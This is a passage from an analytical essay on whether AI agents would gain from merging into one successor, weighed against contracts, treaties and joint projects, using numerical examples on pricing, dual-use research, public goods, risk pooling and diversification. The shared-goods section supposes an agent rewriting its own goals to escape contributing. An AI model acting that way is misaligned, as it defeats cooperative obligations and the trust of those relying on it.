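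Two separate agents can share the fixed cost of a factory by owning it jointly, as they would the telescope. Dai's other main example is pricing. Suppose A is the only maker of a component that costs 1 to produce, and B values the first component at 10, the second at 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. If A must charge a single price, it earns most by charging 6. B then buys five, so A earns 25 and B gains 10. Their combined gain is 35, but it would be 45 at a price of 1. A merged agent would gain the missing 10 by supplying itself with components at cost.

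A contract can also capture this gain. A could charge B a flat fee of 30 and then sell at cost. That would leave A with 30 and B with 15, making both better off. But A may not know what the components are worth to B, which is the familiar problem of private information.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Dai, doubted that conflicting aims explain most of the trouble in large companies. In his experience, the company's plan was too large and complex for any employee to understand, and perfectly loyal workers would have the same problem. He later accepted that conflicting aims probably matter much more. Dai still had some doubts, and noted that many intellectuals had once expected central planning in the Soviet Union to outperform markets.

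Their exchange also shows that gains from scale are hard to separate from conflict. Dai predicted that some countries would put all their productive resources under one AI and outcompete the rest. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear if nobody attacked it. Dai answered that it would survive but fall behind in resources and bargaining power. Falling behind, though, is a loss only relative to a rival. If two agents merge, they get the extra output that comes from size, but neither gains an advantage over the other.

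### Research that rivals do twice

Two agents that work on the same problems separately duplicate each other's research. If each has an income of 100 and spends 20 of it on identical research, sharing the work would save them 20 between them. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that AIs could share much more than human scientists, who have to teach each other slowly through language. An AI that had mastered a field could instantly copy the relevant weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to another AI. On this view, economists who ask how AIs will trade should first explain why AIs would stay separate.

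Readers of that essay objected that AIs that have kept learning separately may no longer store knowledge in compatible ways, and that fitting borrowed knowledge into a working system takes a lot of resources and could introduce something harmful. Some also doubted that one system could hold all the knowledge that an economy's specialized jobs require. A merger removes the motive for sabotage, but combining the two parents' knowledge in a successor might be just as hard as sharing it between them.

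A research agreement could save most of the 20 if the results had only peaceful uses, but military uses can prevent sharing. Suppose A and B are equally strong and divide a prize of 100 according to their strength. A discovers a manufacturing method that would be worth 5 to B and would also raise B's chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%. If A shares it, the total rises to 105, but A's share of the prize falls from 50 to 40. B could offer to pay 12 for the method, which would leave A with 52 and B with 53. But B could then use its new strength to demand more, as in the earlier example of the mountain pass, so A keeps the method secret and the gain of 5 is lost.

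That loss occurs only because A and B are rivals, even though it looks like a failure of scientific cooperation. It therefore belongs with the losses from conflict, alongside arms, war, and the effort spent on guarding secrets and inventing what the other side already knows. It should also shrink as defense gets stronger, because A could sell the method like any other product if it could not help B win a war.

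Dual-use research makes the gain from ending a rivalry larger than military budgets suggest, perhaps much larger for agents whose main business is discovery. But a treaty that removed the danger of attack would release the same knowledge, so a merger would still have to do better than the treaty.

### Shared goods and shared risks

The gains can be far larger when many agents want the same thing. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values private projects a thousand times as much as a good that everyone cares about, so each, acting alone, spends everything on private projects. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of it as one person could produce alone, and would be a thousand times better off by their own standards. Two agents would gain far less, and only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as its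 private projects.

Contracts work less well as the number of agents grows. If every agent has to sign and each is 99% likely to do so, a contract between two succeeds 98% of the time, but a contract among 1,000 succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Suppose instead that 900 signatures out of 1,000 are enough, and that each agent thinks every other is 90% likely to sign. An agent's signature then has about a 4% chance of deciding the outcome, and there is nearly a 50% chance that the others will pay for the good without it. Signing is worthwhile only if the agent values the good at about 13 times its contribution or more. With a million agents and the same percentages, it has to value the good at about 380 times its contribution. Forethought is similarly pessimistic about contracts of this kind, and thinks that Tabarrok's version improves matters only slightly.

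Merging has no clear advantage in providing shared goods, because a merger also has to attract members. If 999 agents merge and build the shared good, the last one can stay outside, enjoy the good and keep all of its resources for itself. Forethought cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that no voluntary procedure in certain classes can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good of this kind. It adds that an agent able to rewrite its goals could stop caring about the good so that nobody would ask it to contribute. Agents that can merge are the most likely to have that ability. Forethought's preferred solution is a government with the power to tax, which has to be able to force its members to contribute but doesn't need to combine their goals.

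Pooling risks is easier to arrange between two agents. Suppose each has an even chance of receiving 100 or nothing, independently of the other. If each agent's utility is the square root of its income, this prospect is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 25. Splitting their combined income equally raises that figure to about 36. Agents with linear utility gain nothing from pooling, because they care only about average income, which stays the same.

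An insurance contract provides the same benefit, but an insured agent has less reason to be careful. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses larger agreements of this kind, in which states agree to share whatever resources they later gain, and warns that these would need much stronger enforcement than exists today. Merging would remove the incentive to be careless at a partner's expense, but the merged agent would still be exposed to any disaster that struck both halves at once.

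### What separate agents provide

Some duplication is useful. If a research team has a 30% chance of solving a problem, two independent teams have a 51% chance that at least one of them will succeed. The second team is wasted only when both succeed, which happens 9% of the time. A merged agent could also fund two teams. But if they shared the same training and assumptions, they might succeed or fail together, and then the second team would add nothing.

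Robin Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* asks why large organizations can't reproduce the advantages of separate ones. He compares a dozen independent companies with a dozen divisions of one company. Each division keeps its own accounts, its managers have the same incentives as before, and the chief executive intervenes only on the rare occasions when coordination would help. In theory, the divisions should do at least as well as the independent companies. But Hanson reads profit data as showing that the largest companies would usually be better off split up. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that chief executives won't leave their divisions alone, because one with little to do would deserve less pay and status.

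A merged agent wouldn't have that motive. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* describes another problem it might avoid, which is that division managers slant what they report to headquarters, so decisions are often better left to whoever has the local information. A merged agent could believe its own divisions and still let them make their own decisions.

The merged agent would find competition harder to copy. Shah objected that the divisions of one company survive or fail together, so nobody learns which would have beaten its competitors. Dai replied that the company could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost more than it contributed to the others. Shah still worried that each division might become a monopoly in its field, leaving nothing to compare it with. The merged agent could run two competing divisions in every field, but that would bring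 back the duplication that the merger was supposed to eliminate.

Separation also keeps one agent's error from spreading to the other, but this protects the agents less than it seems to. Suppose A and B each have a 2% chance of ruining themselves through a mistaken change to their own design. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are ruined is only 0.04%. But if A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks, B's survival doesn't get A any paperclips, and A still faces a 2% risk. A benefits only if B shares some of its goals, can rescue it, or makes the mistake first and so warns A. Third parties who want at least one powerful agent to survive have more reason to value the separation than A or B does.

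A merged agent could get warning of a harmful change by trying each change on an isolated copy. But it can't easily create within itself a part with different goals that would notice and resist a mistake in the compromise, because any part independent enough to do that reliably would be a separate agent again.

### When these gains could be enough

Suppose two agents already have a secure peace without arms. Merging would give them a further gain, but with a 2% risk that the successor is worthless to both. A contract has no such risk but loses part of the gain to negotiation, cheating and unforeseen choices. If the full gain is a fraction G of what they already have, merging is better only when the contract loses more than 0.02 × (1 + G) / G of that gain.

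| Full gain, as a share of what the agents have | Share of the gain that a contract must lose before merging is better |
|---|---|
| 2% | Merging is never better |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% (the telescope, if each agent owns 100) | 22% |
| 60% (the double use at 80% efficiency) | 5.3% |
| 100% (a perfect double use) | 4% |

Small gains can't justify a merger, however bad the contract is. A medium-sized gain can justify one only if the contract works poorly, and agents that can inspect a successor's goals should be able to write fairly good contracts. They can also put a single project under joint control. If a joint agency for the telescope has a 2% chance of failing completely, the expected loss is 1.2, compared with 4.4 for a full merger with the same risk, because a merger puts everything at stake.

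Joint control of one project loses this advantage when the project uses everything the agents own, as the double use does. If the joint agency also had to keep judging what counts as serving both goals, as the builders of a blissful and wise society would, it would in effect be a merged agent. Under these conditions, the gains that do not come from avoiding conflict could justify merging on their own, if the successor was reliable.

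But agents with such compatible goals would also have less to gain by fighting. If A and B split 100 units, a conqueror goes from 50 to 100, so certain victory is attractive unless the winner loses at least 50 units in the war. If they already get 80 each from the double use, a loss of 20 is enough to make war unattractive.
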